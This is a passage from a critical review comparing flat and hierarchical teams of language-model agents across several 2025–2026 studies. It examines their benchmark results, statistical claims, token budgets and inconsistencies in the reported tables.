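- In a centralised team, a coordinating agent divides the task among three workers, then checks and combines their results, for up to five rounds.
- A hybrid team is a centralised team whose workers can also exchange a limited number of direct messages.

Independent and decentralised teams are flat, since no agent has authority over another. A centralised team is strongly hierarchical because its coordinating agent assigns work, checks it and produces the result.

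The table gives average success rates in per cent, rounded.

| Benchmark | What the agent does | One agent | Independent | Decentralised | Centralised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent | Answers an analyst's questions | 35 | 55 | 61 | 63 |
| BrowseComp-Plus | Finds facts across many web pages | 32 | 21 | 35 | 32 |
| Workbench | Completes office tasks with 16 tools | 63 | 56 | 66 | 62 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixes reported faults in real software | 52 | 44 | 49 | 51 |
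| Terminal-Bench | Works at a computer's command line | 34 | 35 | 32 | 28 |
| PlanCraft | Crafts items in the game Minecraft | 57 | 17 | 33 | 28 |

Kim and colleagues report each team's result as a percentage change from the single agent's score. The largest gain was 80.8 per cent (28 percentage points), for the centralised team on Finance Agent, and the largest loss was 70.0 per cent (40 percentage points), for the independent team on PlanCraft. The average change across all teams and benchmarks was −0.3 per cent.

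The decentralised team beat the centralised one on four benchmarks and trailed it on two, with differences of no more than about five points. Differences that small mean little on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, where each configuration attempted only 20 tasks and a single score is uncertain by about 20 points either way. Hybrid teams mostly scored close to centralised ones but took the most turns, an average of 44 per task, compared with 7 for a single agent.

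Kim and colleagues read the traces to explain the contrast between Finance Agent and PlanCraft. On PlanCraft, a single agent asked to craft a diorite wall looked up the recipe, placed the stone and crafted the item in three turns. A centralised team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, though the lookup was instant and every agent could already see the inventory. But on Finance Agent, one worker could read company filings while another followed the news and a third assessed the effect on operations.

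From this they conclude that teams help when a task splits into parts that agents can do in parallel. The conclusion is reasonable, but they did not test it by varying how far a task can be split while keeping the rest of the task fixed. Their complexity score is nearly the same for Finance Agent (0.41) and PlanCraft (0.42), so it doesn't separate the two cases. They also based that score partly on how badly teams did on each benchmark, so it could not have been independent evidence.

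Another weakness is that the computing budgets appear to have been unequal, although Kim and colleagues write that all configurations had the same budget, averaging 4,800 reasoning tokens per trial. A single agent could take at most ten steps, while three workers with three steps in each of five rounds could take 45. In practice, single agents averaged 7.2 turns and centralised teams 27.7. The two had almost the same average success rate, but single agents achieved about three times as many successes per 1,000 tokens, which implies that the centralised teams used about three times as many tokens.

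Kim and colleagues attribute the teams' losses on PlanCraft to a shortage of computing. If the teams did use more computing, that explanation can't be right, and some of their gain on Finance Agent could come from the extra computing.

### The 45 per cent threshold and the prediction equation

Kim and colleagues fitted an equation that predicts a configuration's score from the model's general capability, the number of tools and agents, the single agent's score on the task and several measures of coordination. The main terms involving team size are

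predicted score = … + 0.040 × N − 0.236 × B × N + …

Here N is the logarithm of one plus the number of agents, and B is the single agent's score, both rescaled to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Adding agents raises the predicted score when 0.040 − 0.236 × B is positive. This happens when B is below 0.040 ÷ 0.236, or about 0.17, which corresponds to an ordinary score of roughly 45 per cent. Above this level, according to the equation, a team does worse than one agent.

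The threshold is not very precise, because it depends on the coefficient 0.040, whose 95 per cent confidence interval runs from −0.074 to 0.155. The term that produces the threshold, −0.236, has a p-value of 0.004 in the simplest analysis. This rises above the usual 0.05 cutoff, to 0.105 when Kim and colleagues account for similarities between configurations on the same benchmark, and to 0.084 when they instead correct for testing 19 coefficients at once.

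They nevertheless call this their most robust result, citing p-values of 0.004 and 0.018 from the two stricter analyses. In their tables, those values belong to a different term, the single agent's score by itself. That term's positive coefficient means only that all the arrangements tend to score higher on tasks where a single agent scores well.

Their detailed scores are stronger evidence for the threshold than their equation is. They list nine models for SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench (one more than their total of 260 configurations allows for), giving 18 pairs of model and benchmark. The single agent solved at least 45 per cent of the tasks in nine pairs, and in eight of those no team did better. This is unlikely to be luck, since any of four teams could have beaten the single agent in each pair.

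In all nine pairs below 45 per cent, at least one team beat the single agent. This is weaker evidence, because the best of four noisy team scores will often exceed the single agent's score by chance. GPT-5 nano's results on SWE-bench Verified are more persuasive, because it solved 1 of 20 tasks alone and between 5 and 7 with each kind of team.

The rule of using a team only when a single agent scores below 45 per cent has clear exceptions. On Workbench, the single agent scored 63 per cent, yet the decentralised team scored three points higher. On Terminal-Bench, the single agent scored 34 per cent, and the centralised team scored six points lower.

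The full equation has a cross-validated R² of 0.373. Kim and colleagues fitted the equation to four fifths of the configurations, predicted the remaining fifth, and repeated this for each fifth in turn. An R² of 0 means the predictions are no better than always guessing the average, and 1 means they are perfect. The R² rises to 0.413 when they measure a model's capability by its average single-agent score on the six benchmarks instead of by a general index.

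Little of this comes from the coordination measures. An equation with only the model's capability, the number of tools and the number of agents has an R² of 0.360. Kim and colleagues also report AIC, a statistic that penalises extra terms and is better when lower. It is −238.8 for the short equation and −236.3 for the full one, so the full equation is slightly worse on this measure, although they present its AIC as the best.

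The equation is better at ranking arrangements than at predicting their scores. It identified the best of the five for 87 per cent of the configurations held out of the fit, compared with 20 per cent for random choice and 54 per cent for a rule based on capability alone. However, those configurations came from the same six benchmarks, so the result does not show how well the equation works on new kinds of task. When Kim and colleagues tried three newer models on BrowseComp-Plus, the equation predicted that the hybrid team would do best for all three, scoring 56 per cent. The hybrid teams scored between 39 and 44 per cent, and either the centralised or the decentralised team did best for every model. This failure probably matters more than the 87 per cent result to someone choosing a topology for a new model.

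### What "error amplification" measures

The paper reports that independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times and centralised teams 4.4 times. It is unclear what these figures measure, although they seem to show that a coordinating agent catches mistakes.

Kim and colleagues define two kinds of amplification. The task-level factor has a formula:

A = (share of tasks the team fails) ÷ (share of tasks one agent fails)

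Kim and colleagues define the trace-level factor, the source of 17.2 and 4.4, as a measure of "how much extra computational work arises from inter-agent coordination failures". They estimated it by analysing the tokens in the traces, but give no formula for turning token counts into the factor.

The table lists these factors next to the share of coordination failures, such as misread messages and conflicts over who does what. The task-level row is calculated from the average success rates that Kim and colleagues list alongside the trace-level factors.

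| Measure | One agent | Independent | Decentralised | Centralised | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trace-level amplification | 1.0 | 17.2 | 7.8 | 4.4 | 5.1 |
| Task-level amplification | 1.00 | 1.18 | 0.98 | 1.01 | 1.03 |
| Coordination failures | – | 0% | 3.2% | 1.8% | 12.4% |

Independent teams fail about 18 per cent more tasks than a single agent, not 17 times as many. Centralised teams fail about as many tasks as a single agent, despite a trace-level factor of 4.4. Kim and colleagues put the task-level factors at about 1.1 to 1.3, which doesn't match their own success rates either.

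The verbal definition fits the independent teams especially badly. Their agents never communicate, so Kim and colleagues record no coordination failures for them, yet these teams have the highest factor for extra work due to such failures. They also took only 1.6 times as many turns as a single agent. The trace-level factor must therefore measure something other than total work or the number of wrong answers, but readers cannot tell what it measures without a formula.

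Factual errors were measured separately, using checks designed for each benchmark. Teams with some form of checking (centralised, decentralised and hybrid) made 22.7 per cent fewer of these errors than a single agent on average, and 31.4 per cent fewer on Finance Agent. Independent teams made 4.6 per cent more. Centralised teams did better than a single agent on this measure, although they appear more than four times worse by the trace-level factor.

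Agents in centralised teams also contradicted themselves less often (9.1 per cent of cases) than those in decentralised teams (11.5 per cent) or independent ones (16.8 per cent). They left out information established earlier in 8.3 per cent of cases, compared with 11.2 per cent in decentralised teams and 24.1 per cent in independent ones. Kim and colleagues describe the 8.3 per cent as a reduction of about 67 per cent from the single-agent rate, but they calculate this from the top of a range of 15.8 to 25.2 per cent. From the bottom of that range, the reduction is 47 per cent.

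These figures are error rates under different arrangements, and they don't show that agents detect errors. A rate can fall because an agent notices mistakes or because fewer mistakes occur. A coordinating agent might reduce the number of mistakes by giving each worker a smaller job, without catching any. To show detection, an experimenter would need to trace particular errors from the agent that made them to the agent that rejected them, which is easier when the experimenter has inserted the errors, as in the fault-injection experiments.

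The regression gives no further support, because the trace-level factor has no significant effect on success once Kim and colleagues account for the other measures (p = 0.658). They assigned one fixed value of the factor to each of the five arrangements, so the regression can't separate error amplification from other differences between them. They acknowledge that efficiency and overhead explain the differences in performance better than the spread of errors does.

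The comparison with independent teams also depends on how those teams combine their outputs. Concatenating three outputs keeps any mistakes in them, but agents that never communicate can still vote, which can filter out a mistake made by only one of them. The results for independent teams are therefore evidence against combining answers without checking them, but provide little evidence about the effect of working separately.

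### Equals against leaders, with small models

*Can Lessons From Human Teams Be Applied to Multi-Agent Systems?*, by Rasika Muralidharan and colleagues, provides the strongest evidence for flat teams. The backbone models were small versions of Llama, Qwen, Mistral and DeepSeek, with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The teams answered multiple-choice questions about common sense (CommonsenseQA), questions that need several steps of inference (StrategyQA) and questions about social situations (Social IQa). They also classified online posts as implicit hate, explicit hate or neither (Implicit Hate).

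The flat teams revised their answers for two to four rounds and then took a majority vote. In the hierarchical teams, the leader read the subordinates' replies, sent new instructions and made the final decision. The leader either supervised three subordinates directly or had a layer of managers in between.

Muralidharan and colleagues report that flat teams scored 5.26 points higher on average (p = 0.019). The direction of the difference is fairly clear, but its size differs between two of their tables. One lists each model's score on each task, and the other gives the average difference per task with a statistical test.

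| Task | Flat team's lead for each of the four models | Average of those leads | Average difference in the second table |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 7 to 16 points | 10.8 | 9.54 |
| StrategyQA | 6 to 16 points | 9.3 | 5.89 |
| Social IQa | 7 to 14 points | 9.5 | 0.89 |
| Implicit Hate | −5 to 7 points | 3.3 | −1.38 |
| All four | −5 to 16 points | 8.2 | 3.7 |

The two tables conflict on Social IQa. The four figures in the first are all between 7 and 14, so they cannot average to the 0.89 in the second. The overall average is 8.2 points by one table and 3.7 by the other, and neither equals 5.26. The tables may cover different team sizes or numbers of rounds, but Muralidharan and colleagues do not specify this. Their conclusion that structure makes no significant difference on Social IQa and Implicit Hate is based on the second table. In the first, flat teams had a clear lead on Social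 IQa with every model.

The unequal team sizes matter less than one might expect. Flat teams scored about the same with three, five or seven members. On StrategyQA, for instance, every combination of team size and number of rounds scored between 63.5 and 65.0 per cent. The smallest flat team also produces three answers, the same number that the leader receives from three subordinates.

The depth of the hierarchy mattered much more. Teams with a leader and three subordinates beat those with an added layer of managers by 22 points on both CommonsenseQA and StrategyQA, 20 on Social IQa and 8 on Implicit Hate. If the published score for hierarchical teams is a plain average of the two kinds, the smaller hierarchy would score about 11, 11, 10 and 4 points above that average, which is as large as the flat teams' lead in the first table. The layer of managers would then account for the whole disadvantage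 of hierarchy, and a single leader would do as well as a vote. Publishing separate scores for the two hierarchies would show whether this is right.

The procedures also differ in ways other than authority. Members of a flat team read each other's full answers, while subordinates see the question and an instruction, which must be under ten words after the first round. The leader can also overrule a correct majority, which a vote would keep. The researchers could separate these effects with their existing traces by taking a majority vote among the subordinates' last answers. If that vote scored as well as the flat teams, the leader's final choice would be the problem, and if it scored worse, the instructions would be.

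Neither the flat nor the hierarchical teams are compared with a single agent answering the same questions alone, so the flat teams could be better than the hierarchical ones and still be a waste of computing.

### A simulated company against its flat version

Wang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *OrgAgent*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. Their system divides agents into three layers. In the governance layer, agents titled chief executive, chief technology and chief operating officer plan the work and decide how many workers to use and what skills they should have. In the execution layer, a drafter writes an answer and, depending on the plan, a reviewer criticises it and a specialist helps with difficult parts. In the compliance layer, one agent writes the final answer in the form the benchmark requires, and another checks its format.

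In the flat version, the officers, drafter, reviewer, specialist and final answer-writer shared one discussion of up to three rounds, and the format check remained a separate step. The third arrangement was a single agent. They tested all three on MuSiQue, whose questions need facts from several paragraphs; MuSR, which requires reasoning about long stories; and SQuAD 2.0, which mixes questions that can be answered from a given passage with questions that cannot.

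| Benchmark and model | Score: one agent | Score: flat | Score: hierarchical | Tokens: one agent | Tokens: flat | Tokens: hierarchical |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue, GPT-5 mini | 51.3 | 50.3 | 69.0 | 2,778 | 28,479 | 11,408 |
| MuSiQue, GPT-OSS-120B | 38.0 | 48.4 | 57.6 | 2,687 | 25,209 | 12,046 |
| MuSiQue, Llama 3.1 8B | 11.5 | 14.6 | 32.6 | 2,370 | 51,425 | 12,322 |
| MuSR, GPT-5 mini | 29.0 | 62.5 | 64.8 | 1,603 | 13,419 | 7,195 |
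| MuSR, GPT-OSS-120B | 50.7 | 69.0 | 59.5 | 1,328 | 12,700 | 5,994 |
| MuSR, Llama 3.1 8B | 10.3 | 37.4 | 34.0 | 1,061 | 25,600 | 5,912 |
| SQuAD 2.0, GPT-5 mini | 31.3 | 28.8 | 63.4 | 458 | 15,683 | 3,245 |
| SQuAD 2.0, GPT-OSS-120B | 26.6 | 31.1 | 63.1 | 425 | 13,021 | 3,318 |
| SQuAD 2.0, Llama 3.1 8B | 24.9 | 28.2 | 44.8 | 240 | 22,806 | 5,188 |

The hierarchy won seven of the nine comparisons with the flat team, losing on MuSR with two of the three models. The flat team used 1.9 to 4.8 times as many tokens as the hierarchy in all nine, so extra computing cannot explain the hierarchy's lead over it. The hierarchy used 4 to 22 times as many tokens as the single agent, and Wang and colleagues did not give the single agent a comparable budget, for example by letting it answer several times and vote.

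On SQuAD 2.0, the scores of GPT-5 mini and GPT-OSS-120B roughly doubled, partly because the hierarchy declined to answer more often. On questions with no answer in the passage, the single agent never abstained, the flat team abstained at most 3 per cent of the time, and the hierarchy abstained 19 to 37 per cent of the time. These extra abstentions are a real improvement, but they can't account for the whole gain. GPT-5 mini's abstention rate on these questions rose by about 20 points, which would add about 10 points to its overall score if half of the test questions were unanswerable. Its actual gain over the flat team was 35 points.

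The rest may have to do with the length of the answers. The score on MuSiQue and SQuAD 2.0 is F1, which combines precision P (the share of words in the team's answer that belong to the correct one) and recall R (the share of words in the correct answer that the team included):

F1 = 2 × P × R ÷ (P + R)

If the correct answer has two words and an agent gives them within a ten-word sentence, its recall is 1, its precision is 0.2 and its F1 is 0.33. An agent that knew every answer but always replied in full sentences could score about as low as the single agents and flat teams did here. In the hierarchy, one agent decides the final answer and is responsible for meeting the benchmark's requirements for it. The flat team also includes that agent, but only as one participant in a discussion.

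Wang and colleagues do not report answer lengths, so this remains a guess. It fits their observation that the hierarchy helped less on the multiple-choice exams MMLU and MMLU-Pro, where wordiness does not affect the score once the agent has picked an option. It also fits the results on MuSR, which they score by exact match and where the hierarchy had no consistent lead.

The hierarchy and the flat team differ in more than authority. The hierarchy's governance layer can decide that one drafter is enough and leave out the reviewer and specialist, whereas every role in the flat team joins the discussion. A "strict" setting of the hierarchy, with tight limits on interaction, used about a tenth of the flat team's tokens or less on SQuAD 2.0 and scored nearly as well as the hierarchy's other settings. Much of the advantage may therefore come from having fewer agents talk at once. The experiment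 supports this particular hierarchy over this particular flat team, but showing that the chain of command was responsible would require testing a smaller flat team with a designated answer-writer.

### The same agents on rewritten graphs

*Architectural Design, Not Only Model Intelligence, Governs Multi-Agent LLM Performance* (Orogat, Rostam and Mansour, 2026) presents MAFBench, a test suite built from existing benchmarks. It comes closest to changing only which agents can message each other. For the coordination tests, the researchers rearranged the connections in a network of agents into a chain, a hierarchy or a centralised structure, keeping the model, prompts and tasks the same. Each agent could exchange messages only with its direct neighbours. The networks had 4, 8, 16, 50 or 100 agents.

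"Hierarchical" here describes the shape of the network, and no agent can give orders. Orogat and colleagues implemented the "centralised" structure as a fully connected graph, in which every agent can message every other. Kim and colleagues would call this decentralised, and Huang and colleagues would call it flat.

The tasks are puzzles about the network. Consensus requires all agents to settle on the same value, and leader election requires exactly one agent to become leader. Colouring has each agent pick a colour that differs from its neighbours' colours, and matching has agents pair off with a neighbour.

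For consensus and leader election, Orogat and colleagues set the number of rounds at 2D + 1, where D is the largest number of steps between any two agents. A chain of 16 agents has D = 15 and needs 31 rounds, while a fully connected group of any size has D = 1 and needs three. They dropped the chains of 50 and 100 agents because these would need more than 40 rounds (199 for the chain of 100). Only the fully connected group reached consensus reliably as the number of agents grew. With 100 agents, it also used fewer tokens than the hierarchy, 2.6 million against 8.3 million, because it finished in fewer rounds.

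Matching gave the opposite result. With 50 agents, the fully connected group had a success rate of 0.24, compared with 0.80 for the hierarchy. A plausible reason is that an agent with 49 possible partners is likely to choose one who has chosen somebody else. But the fully connected group also had only three rounds at this size, compared with eight in the smaller groups, which may explain the low rate instead. On colouring, hierarchies and two of the three kinds of irregular network all scored 0.97 or 0.98 with 100 agents.

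Orogat and colleagues ran each configuration once, which is enough to make a difference between 0.24 and 0.80 noteworthy, but not one between 0.66 and 0.68. The tasks are also rather far from ordinary work, since the agents have nothing to research or write and each puzzle is difficult only because no agent can see the whole network. The experiment therefore isolates how information spreads, but it is a poor guide to whether a manager improves a piece of software.

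### Why the results disagree

The effect of the task has the best experimental support. Kim and colleagues kept their models and arrangements fixed, and the same centralised team gained 28 points on Finance Agent but lost 29 on PlanCraft. Orogat and colleagues found that the best network for consensus was the worst for matching. A result from commonsense questions therefore can't be assumed to carry over to reading comprehension. Explanations of why a task favours a particular structure are still conjecture, including the idea that it depends on how easily the task splits into parts.

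The strength of the model also matters, at least for the choice between a team and a single agent. On SWE-bench Verified, every kind of team improved GPT-5 nano's results but worsened those of Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. There is less evidence on whether model strength affects the choice between flat and hierarchical teams. Small models might perform poorly as leaders, which would explain the results of Muralidharan and colleagues. But in OrgAgent the hierarchy beat the flat team on two of three benchmarks with Llama 3.1 8B, a model in the same size range, so size alone can't explain why the two studies disagree.

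Small models can fail to follow a required output format, which could hurt a hierarchy. Orogat and colleagues tested a planning feature in CrewAI that requires the model to write its plan in a fixed format. On school mathematics problems, Qwen-7B broke the format 85 per cent of the time, and its accuracy fell from 13.0 to 3.4 per cent. When the same model wrote its plan as free text, accuracy rose to 28.7 per cent. The strongest models they tested never broke the format. A leader that has to write a separate instruction for each subordinate faces a similar demand, and if it gets the layout wrong, its subordinates may receive nothing useful. Muralidharan and colleagues do not report how often this happened in their teams.

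The effect of mixing strong and weak models may also depend on topology. On BrowseComp-Plus, Kim and colleagues replaced some of the GPT-5 agents in a team with the much weaker GPT-5 nano. In centralised teams the score fell from 34 per cent to 19 or 21, depending on whether the weak model did the work or the coordinating. In decentralised teams it rose from 50 per cent to 51 or 56. With Google's models, the score fell similarly in centralised teams, while in decentralised teams it rose or fell slightly, depending on how many of the agents were weak. Agents in a debate may be able to ignore a weak member, while a weak coordinator or weak workers affect everything a hierarchy produces. However, these are single runs on one benchmark, and they tested less capable agents, not agents that actively introduce errors.

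The rule for reaching the final answer could explain much of the conflict, but none of the experiments isolates its effect. Muralidharan and colleagues had peers vote, but had a leader decide for subordinates. In OrgAgent, a specialised agent writes the hierarchy's final answer, while the flat team writes its answer during discussion. In Kim and colleagues' study, the independent teams, unlike the decentralised ones, neither converse nor make a common decision. A rule that suits the benchmark could make either topology look good, because voting works well when there are four options to choose from and a careful final writer works well when the score penalises extra words.

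Job titles are a less likely cause. Orogat and colleagues told a single GPT-4o-mini agent that it was a data scientist, a researcher, an analyst or an engineer, and its results on machine-learning tasks hardly changed. Step-by-step instructions from experts raised its F1 score on one dataset from about 42 to at least 96. If this carries over to teams, calling an agent "chief executive" does little by itself, and any benefit comes from the procedure it follows.

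These comparisons also don't isolate the effect of authority, because each changes the agent in charge along with who reads what, how many agents speak and who writes the answer. Agachan and colleagues' experiment on a manager's power to demand revision comes closer to isolating it, but uses open-ended tasks without an answer key.

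## Controlled comparisons on open-ended reports and designs

A business report or a software design has no answer key, so a manager who rejects a draft has to rely on judgement, as does anyone who scores the finished work. Two experiments from 2026 compared team structures on such work, and both relied mainly on language models for the scoring. In one, reports were slightly worse when a manager could send work back. In the other, the highest-rated software designs came from a team whose reviewer demanded complete rewrites.

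### A manager who can send work back

Agachan and colleagues at Leiden University had agents write business reports on 43 gaming laptops, using product specifications and customer reviews from Amazon. A flat team and a hierarchical team each wrote one report per laptop, for 86 runs in total. The researchers were testing two conflicting predictions about how workers respond to a manager's criticism. Organisation theory suggests that criticism forces workers to take clearer positions, while research on sycophancy, the tendency of language models to go along with criticism whether or not it is right, suggests that they will write vaguer text.

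In both teams, a researcher first collects specifications and reviews, an analyst looks for patterns and causes, a writer produces a six-section report, and a critic uses a search tool to check its claims against the source material. The flat team stops there, so nobody revises the report even if the critic finds a mistake. In the hierarchical team, the manager may return work up to twice, with an instruction on what to fix. The manager's authority exists only in the prompt, since a worker would face no penalty for ignoring the instruction.

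For each laptop, the researchers drew a model for each role from a pool of five (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen 3.5, GLM-5 and Mistral Large 3). Both teams used the same draw, so neither could gain an advantage from having a stronger writer.

The same five models then scored every report from 1 to 5. "Writing clarity" is the average of structure, coherence and conciseness, and "utility" is the average of actionability, analysis of root causes and strategic depth. A separate program compared the technical specifications in each report with the product listing. The effect size for paired reports is

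d = (average of flat score − hierarchical score) ÷ (standard deviation of those differences).

| Measure | Flat | Hierarchical | d | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utility | 4.72 | 4.62 | 0.42 | 0.009 |
| Writing clarity | 4.45 | 4.36 | 0.34 | 0.030 |
| Specification accuracy | 4.52 | 4.54 | −0.05 | 0.76 |
| Hedging words per 1,000 words | 3.3 | 5.0 | −0.61 | <0.001 |
| Words per report | 1,036 | 1,046 | −0.05 | 0.76 |
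| Tokens per run | 49,370 | 74,781 | – | – |

The flat team led by only about 0.09 points on each of utility and clarity. The values of d look larger because the differences between paired reports did not vary much. Most of the lead came from strategic depth and conciseness. The hierarchy also used 51.5 per cent more tokens and took 34 per cent longer.

### What revision did to the text

Agachan and colleagues recovered every draft from the run logs, which let them see when the two teams' reports began to differ. The hierarchical writer's first drafts contained 3.6 hedging words (such as "may" and "could") per 1,000 words, close to the flat team's 3.3. These drafts also matched the flat team's reports in length and variety of vocabulary.

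In the 31 runs where the writer produced a second draft, hedging words rose from 3.5 to 5.4 per 1,000 and the text grew by an average of 38 words. In a typical revision, about 88 per cent of the words came from the previous draft in the same order. None of the 34 revisions was a substantial rewrite, and one writer returned its draft unchanged. The researchers conclude that a writer told to revise softens its claims and adds qualifications rather than reconsidering its analysis.

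The counts of hedging words are the strongest evidence in the experiment, because they come from texts by the same model about the same laptop and do not depend on the judges. The difference is small in absolute terms, though, with about six hedging words in the average hierarchical report and about four in the average flat report.

The evidence that the softer text is worse is weaker. Agachan and colleagues acknowledge that a count of hedging words can't distinguish evasion from justified caution. The critic's search tool labels claims as verified, partially verified or unverified, and a writer who learns that a claim has only partial support ought to write "may". The researchers infer harm from the scores of the finished reports, but they don't report judges' scores for the first drafts. They already have the texts, so they could test the inference directly by scoring the first and second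 drafts from those 31 runs side by side.

Clarity was also 0.14 points lower for each time the manager sent work back. The manager chose when to do this, so weak drafts may have led to more interventions. Excluding three runs in which the manager asked for a third intervention and the software blocked it halves the difference to 0.07 points. In one of those runs, the software appended 576 words of the analyst's output to the writer's 923-word draft, which could easily have lowered its clarity score for reasons unrelated to revision.

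The number of interventions is also a poor measure of revision. In 15 of the 17 runs with two interventions, the writer produced only two drafts, as in the runs with one. The second intervention usually sent the report back to the critic for another check. Average clarity was 4.39 in runs with one intervention and 4.36 in runs with two.

In the 11 runs where the manager never intervened, the hierarchical reports scored slightly but not significantly higher than their flat counterparts. This is consistent with the harm coming from revision rather than from having a manager. But the manager presumably left those drafts alone because they looked good, so the comparison is biased towards the hierarchy.

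### Weak agreement among the judges

The five judges agreed poorly on the scores. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance, was between 0.08 and 0.17 for clarity and between 0.22 and 0.30 for utility. This was partly because GPT-5.4 marked more severely than the others, which matters less when each judge compares two reports on the same laptop. On utility, all five favoured the flat team on average, and the result stayed significant whichever judge Agachan and colleagues left out. The clarity result is less secure because GPT-5.4 slightly favoured the hierarchy, and leaving out any one of three other judges raises the p-value above 0.05.

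Two people also compared the reports on 20 of the laptops, without knowing which team had written which. They preferred the flat team's report in 21 of the 39 cases where they had a preference, close to an even split (p = 0.75). One chose it in 14 of 20 pairs and the other in 7 of 19. This check neither confirms nor refutes the models' preference.

Model judges might mark hedged text down even when its content is sound. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) tested this by adding phrases such as "I'm not sure" to answers without changing their content. With one set of correct answers, GPT-4o accepted 93 per cent of the originals but 74 per cent of the hedged versions. Human judges' accuracy hardly changed, at 87.3 per cent without hedging and 87.0 per cent with it.

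Those phrases are much blunter than an occasional "may", and the judges were models from 2024. Another of those judges, GPT-4-turbo, showed almost no such bias on the same answers. Still, if all five Leiden judges scored hedged text slightly lower, leaving out one judge at a time would not reveal the bias. To detect it, one could remove the added hedges from the finished reports and score them again.

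### Authority, revision and verification

The experiment confounds the manager's authority with revision, because only the hierarchical team revises its report. Most of those revisions came after the critic had read the draft, so the comparison is largely between acting on a review and ignoring it. Adding a third team, in which the writer reads the critic's comments and decides for itself whether to revise, would separate the effect of authority from that of revision. If that team's reports also became more hedged, the manager's authority would not be the cause of the hedging.

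Agachan and colleagues propose, as a rule for designers, that a manager's authority is worth the overhead when the manager can verify the work and harmful when the manager can only offer opinions. The experiment suggests this rule but does not test it, because the researchers never varied how much the manager could verify.

Only the technical specifications in the reports had clear right answers. The program that originally scored their accuracy made many errors, such as mistaking a graphics card's memory for the laptop's main memory. When the researchers built a stricter check, they found that 85 of the 86 reports stated every specification correctly. The teams therefore had almost no room to differ on accuracy, and a manager who could verify specifications perfectly would have had almost nothing to correct.

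They support the rule with earlier studies, in which OrgAgent's hierarchy did well on questions with checkable answers and the flat teams of Muralidharan and colleagues did well on social reasoning. The second example fits the rule badly, because those flat teams also won on multiple-choice questions with an answer key. As future work, Agachan and colleagues suggest a better test, which would compare revisions triggered by a failed check with revisions triggered by a manager's opinion.

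### Twelve ways to review a software design

*LLM Consortium for Software Design Refinement* (Kanamarlapudi and Praveen K, 2026) compared many more arrangements. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the designs for eight systems, from a URL shortener to a collaborative editor, with five repetitions of each. Three models (GPT-OSS-120B, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6) scored the designs from 1 to 5 on twelve dimensions. The overall score gives each Claude model twice the weight of GPT-OSS.

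| Variant | What the agents do | Overall | GPT-OSS | Opus | Sonnet | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewrite demands | A "principal architect" rejects sections and demands new ones | 4.64 | 4.42 | 4.55 | 4.83 | $0.43 |
| Cross-model review | GPT-OSS reviews Gemini's design | 4.61 | 4.47 | 4.41 | 4.87 | $0.27 |
| Rotating leader | Three agents take turns leading and reviewing | 4.60 | 4.47 | 4.46 | 4.80 | $0.54 |
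| Specialist panel | Reviewers for security, scalability and reliability | 4.55 | 4.44 | 4.41 | 4.75 | $0.18 |
| Single attempt | One agent, no revision | 4.51 | 4.34 | 4.36 | 4.75 | $0.08 |
| Self-refinement | One agent revises its own work | 4.50 | 4.35 | 4.34 | 4.74 | $0.33 |
| Same-model review | Gemini reviews Gemini's design | 4.49 | 4.37 | 4.29 | 4.76 | $0.42 |
| Accept or reject | A reviewer passes or rejects the design | 4.43 | 4.35 | 4.26 | 4.64 | $0.20 |
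| Debate | Agents argue positions and a judge combines them | 4.35 | 4.39 | 4.20 | 4.49 | $0.15 |
| Merge with rubric | An agent merges three designs, guided by the scoring criteria | 4.33 | 4.30 | 4.16 | 4.51 | $0.34 |
| Plain merge | An agent merges three designs | 3.75 | 3.94 | 3.44 | 3.97 | $0.34 |
| Dialectical merge | An agent merges three designs by a dialectical method | 3.66 | 3.73 | 3.60 | 3.68 | $0.33 |

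The experiment starts from three choices: whether authority is central or shared, whether agents have the same role or specialised ones, and whether they cooperate or oppose each other. These give eight combinations, but the twelve variants aren't spread evenly across them and also differ in their prompts, models and number of rounds. Kanamarlapudi and Praveen K compare variants with each other and do not estimate a separate effect for any of the three choices. The results therefore can't show whether central authority improves a design.

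The paper reports 520 runs, but twelve variants, eight tasks and five repetitions make only 480. Thirteen variants would make 520, and the variant labels skip from v6 to v8, so the researchers may have run a thirteenth variant and left it out. Because they don't explain the discrepancy, readers can't tell whether the ranking is complete.

The paper also overstates how much the evaluators agreed. Its abstract says that all three ranked the rewrite variant first and cross-model review second. In the detailed scores, only Opus ranks the rewrite variant first. GPT-OSS and Sonnet both rank cross-model review first, while Opus ranks it fourth. The overall lead of 0.03 points is too small to show which is better. Weighting the evaluators equally, rather than giving the Claude models extra weight, produces the same overall ranking.

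### Why rewriting and a second model came out on top

Comparing the two variants with a hostile reviewer, which differ by 0.21 points, gives some indication of why rewriting helped. When the reviewer could only accept or reject, the designer responded to a rejection by adding paragraphs without changing the architecture. In the rewrite variant, the reviewer had six stated grounds for rejection, such as failing to explain why an alternative was worse, and the designer had instructions to discard each rejected section and start again.

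Kanamarlapudi and Praveen K attribute the improvement entirely to the reviewer's prompt, but they also describe a change to the designer's prompt. The rewrite variant also ran for up to five rounds and cost twice as much. In three quarters of its runs, the reviewer was still rejecting the design when the rounds ran out. The improvement could come from more specific criticism, the instruction to start again or the additional computing, none of which changes who sends messages to whom.

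The largest reported gains are in scalability and security. This is puzzling because neither is one of the scoring rubric's twelve dimensions. The prompt required every design to include a section on each, so some of the detailed figures may come from a different set of criteria.

The evidence for cross-model review is clearer. Replacing a Gemini reviewer with GPT-OSS raised the overall score by 0.11 points (d = 0.96, p = 0.0001). GPT-OSS was also one of the evaluators, but bias towards designs that followed its own advice can't explain the gain, because the Opus and Sonnet scores rose slightly more (0.12 and 0.11 points) than the GPT-OSS scores (0.10).

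Kanamarlapudi and Praveen K think that a model from another family notices problems that Gemini overlooks. GPT-OSS, the reviewer, raised more specific concerns about simultaneous operations and error handling. Their explanation is plausible and fits Zhang and colleagues' finding that debates improved when the agents ran on different models. However, the experiment includes only one pair of models, with Gemini always as the designer, so GPT-OSS may simply be a better reviewer than Gemini. Having Gemini review designs by GPT-OSS, and GPT-OSS review its own, would distinguish the two explanations.

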